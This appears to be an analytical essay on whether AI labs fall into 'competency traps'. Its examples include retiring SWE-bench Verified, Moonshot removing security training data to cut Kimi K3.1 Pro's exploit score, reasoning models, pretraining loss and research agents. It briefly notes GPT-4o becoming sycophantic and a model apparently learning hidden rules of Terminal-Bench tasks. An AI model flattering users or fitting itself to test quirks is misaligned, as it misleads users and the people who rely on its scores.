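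This looks more like ordinary maintenance than an escape from a trap. OpenAI had better tests available, and lack of practice did not make them look worse. It dropped the old one only after progress had slowed, when the scores could no longer do much for its reputation. The announcement covers only what OpenAI reports in public, so the company may have kept using the test internally. Still, a lab dependent on a metric would be unlikely to pay engineers to find the metric's faults and then publish them. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

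### Kimi K3.1 Pro and a lower hacking score

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 with a lower score on one test than it could have had. The company made the model by giving its earlier model, Kimi K3, much more post-training. As this training increased, the model got steadily better at breaking into software. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning.

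Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone run it, and couldn't recall them once people had downloaded them. It therefore removed security material from both stages of training but kept the general coding tasks. It measured the effect with an internal test based on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the program, its source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code the model chooses. The table gives the results from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

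| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removals | 90.5% |

The removals doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but erased only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3. Maier rightly calls the cut more modest than Moonshot's presentation suggests, but it was large enough for the company's stated purpose of not extending what freely available models could do. By Moonshot's figures, the full version would have beaten DeepSeek's model and the released version did not.

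An internal test can't show how much the change reduces real attacks. Criminals may not need a model that solves 90% of such tasks if one that solves 81% is free. People who download the weights can also train the model further and might restore some of the lost skill. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes UK and US government tests of the earlier model on a different benchmark, ExploitBench, but those results can't confirm the effect of the removals because Moonshot made them after the tests.

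Moonshot's decision to leave out some of the data is a clear counterexample to the idea that labs always take the highest score they can get. It isn't an escape from a competency trap, because Moonshot kept its normal method instead of replacing it with a better one. The omission also did little harm where customers would notice. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports 65.7%, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. Moonshot competed hard on that benchmark, and the model seems to have learned some of the hidden rules of its tasks.

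The same post shows why exploitation is attractive. Moonshot had reorganized its reinforcement learning so that each addition of computing power "delivers stable, predictable returns", which a new method can rarely offer. Safety was easier to fit into this system because Moonshot could score the risk and measure how each change affected it. A risk with no such test, like emotional dependence on a chatbot, would have been much harder to weigh against a coding score.

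### The move to reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model. Until then, developers had mostly improved language models by pretraining bigger ones on more text. OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning so that it could do better by using more computing power on each question.

Developers judge pretraining by its loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that reasoning at length does not improve this measure. A lab that judged every idea by pretraining loss would have seen no benefit in o1.

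OpenAI must have relied on other evidence, probably including benchmarks, since reasoning models did especially well on maths and coding problems. A public test could show that a new approach was better, as it had with AlexNet in 2012. Other leading developers soon built reasoning models too, and OpenAI also kept working on pretraining.

A better method clearly existed in this case. It is harder to tell whether it ever looked worse because engineers had less practice with it, since launch results describe a finished model. A competency trap would have formed in the months or years before launch, when an early version might have scored below an ordinary model that engineers had spent years tuning. The case shows that a leading lab can invest heavily in a method whose advantage does not show up in one of its central measures. Polaroid's managers failed to do something similar when they judged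 digital cameras by the standards of the film business.

### Pretraining loss as a guide

OpenAI later published some of its internal loss figures. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, argued that most AI techniques draw on an intelligence that comes from a much simpler process, training a model to predict a huge amount of text. He proposed that developers use the quality of these predictions to compare models and to set shared safety standards. The measure is

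log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p_i

where N is the number of words or word fragments in a text and p_i is the probability the model gave to the ith one before seeing it. Lower is better. OpenAI tests its models on code from its own software that it keeps out of their training data. By its figures, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gave to the correct next fragment rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

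In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results of 13 OpenAI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. The recent rate is less certain because it is based on only some of the models and covers less than a year.

Loss avoids several weaknesses of public benchmarks. It has no answer format for a model to practise, and rivals can't train on a private text. It can also reflect improvements too small to change a benchmark score, and it can keep falling for years after a benchmark has saturated. OpenAI didn't publish its record until November, so until then it had no public audience to impress with it. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the record gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position.

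But loss can still favour a practised method over a new one. In the worked example, method B needed five trials to overtake method A, and a more precise measure would only have shown more clearly that B was behind on the first trial. Labs can partly correct for this by plotting how loss falls as they add computing power, since a method that starts behind may improve faster. But the plot doesn't show how much a method would improve if engineers spent another year on it.

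A base model's loss also does not reflect later training. The GPT-4o update added training after pretraining, so if the base model stayed the same, its loss would have been identical before and after the model became sycophantic. Moonshot likewise raised its hacking score from 33.3% to 81% mainly by training an existing model further.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much models improve in ways that loss doesn't measure. He found that, among open reasoning models with the same loss, scores on an index of many benchmarks still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The result was similar whether he measured loss on code, web pages or mixed text, so OpenAI's choice to measure it on code may not matter much. He doubts that the figure would hold for the leading closed models, especially if a safety agreement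 limited loss and labs put all their effort into other kinds of training.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers loss a good candidate for one measure among several, which seems right for steering research as well. OpenAI's record does not meet the conditions for a competency trap, because it does not identify a better method that the company has neglected. It shows pretraining, the familiar method, improving faster than before, which makes continued investment look sensible. But outsiders can study a trap only where they can see both the measure and the ideas that scored badly on it. Public benchmarks at least let them examine the test. When a lab relies on private measures, a trap could be just as strong and much harder to detect, and publishing the scores of successful models solves only part of that problem.

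### AI agents and quick scores

OpenAI also measures how much of its research AI agents can do. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

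OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses measures of output that include lines of code changed, research experiments and an index of model capability. These are useful for tracking how quickly work gets done, but they resemble the patent count in Benner's example of a company that judges its inventions by how many patents it has. A researcher who spends three months working out why a standard test is misleading may change little code and run few experiments.

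Agents will plausibly push labs toward research that can be scored quickly, though OpenAI's figures don't test this inference. Suppose a lab has two equally promising research directions, and in each, one in 20 completed experiments leads to a useful improvement. In the first direction, a program can score the results, and agents complete 80% of the experiments. In the second, people have to judge the results, and agents complete 25%. For every 100 experiments the lab starts in each direction, it will get four improvements from the first and about one from the second. If the lab then moves resources to the first direction, agents and staff will gain more practice there and the difference will grow.

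OpenAI's figures don't fit this argument well. Agents did badly on code for running models, even though a program can check whether that code works and how fast it is. Ease of scoring therefore doesn't fully explain what agents are good at. The work may be difficult for other reasons, such as the number of connected systems involved.

Agents could also weaken the trap. A lab with thousands of agents could run the disappointing early trials of many methods at once and see which ones improve. This would help most with training recipes, where the lab already trusts its way of judging results, and less with finding new ways to judge them. METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models had designed for them were useful, so agents may increase the number of experiments much faster than they improve the tests used to judge the results.

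People still choose most of the research directions. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, high-level planning is a small part of the agents' work, which is mostly coding, running evaluations, fixing infrastructure and monitoring. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agent work a day. At that scale, agents can influence a lab's direction without doing any planning, because researchers will find it easier to pursue ideas that agents can test overnight.
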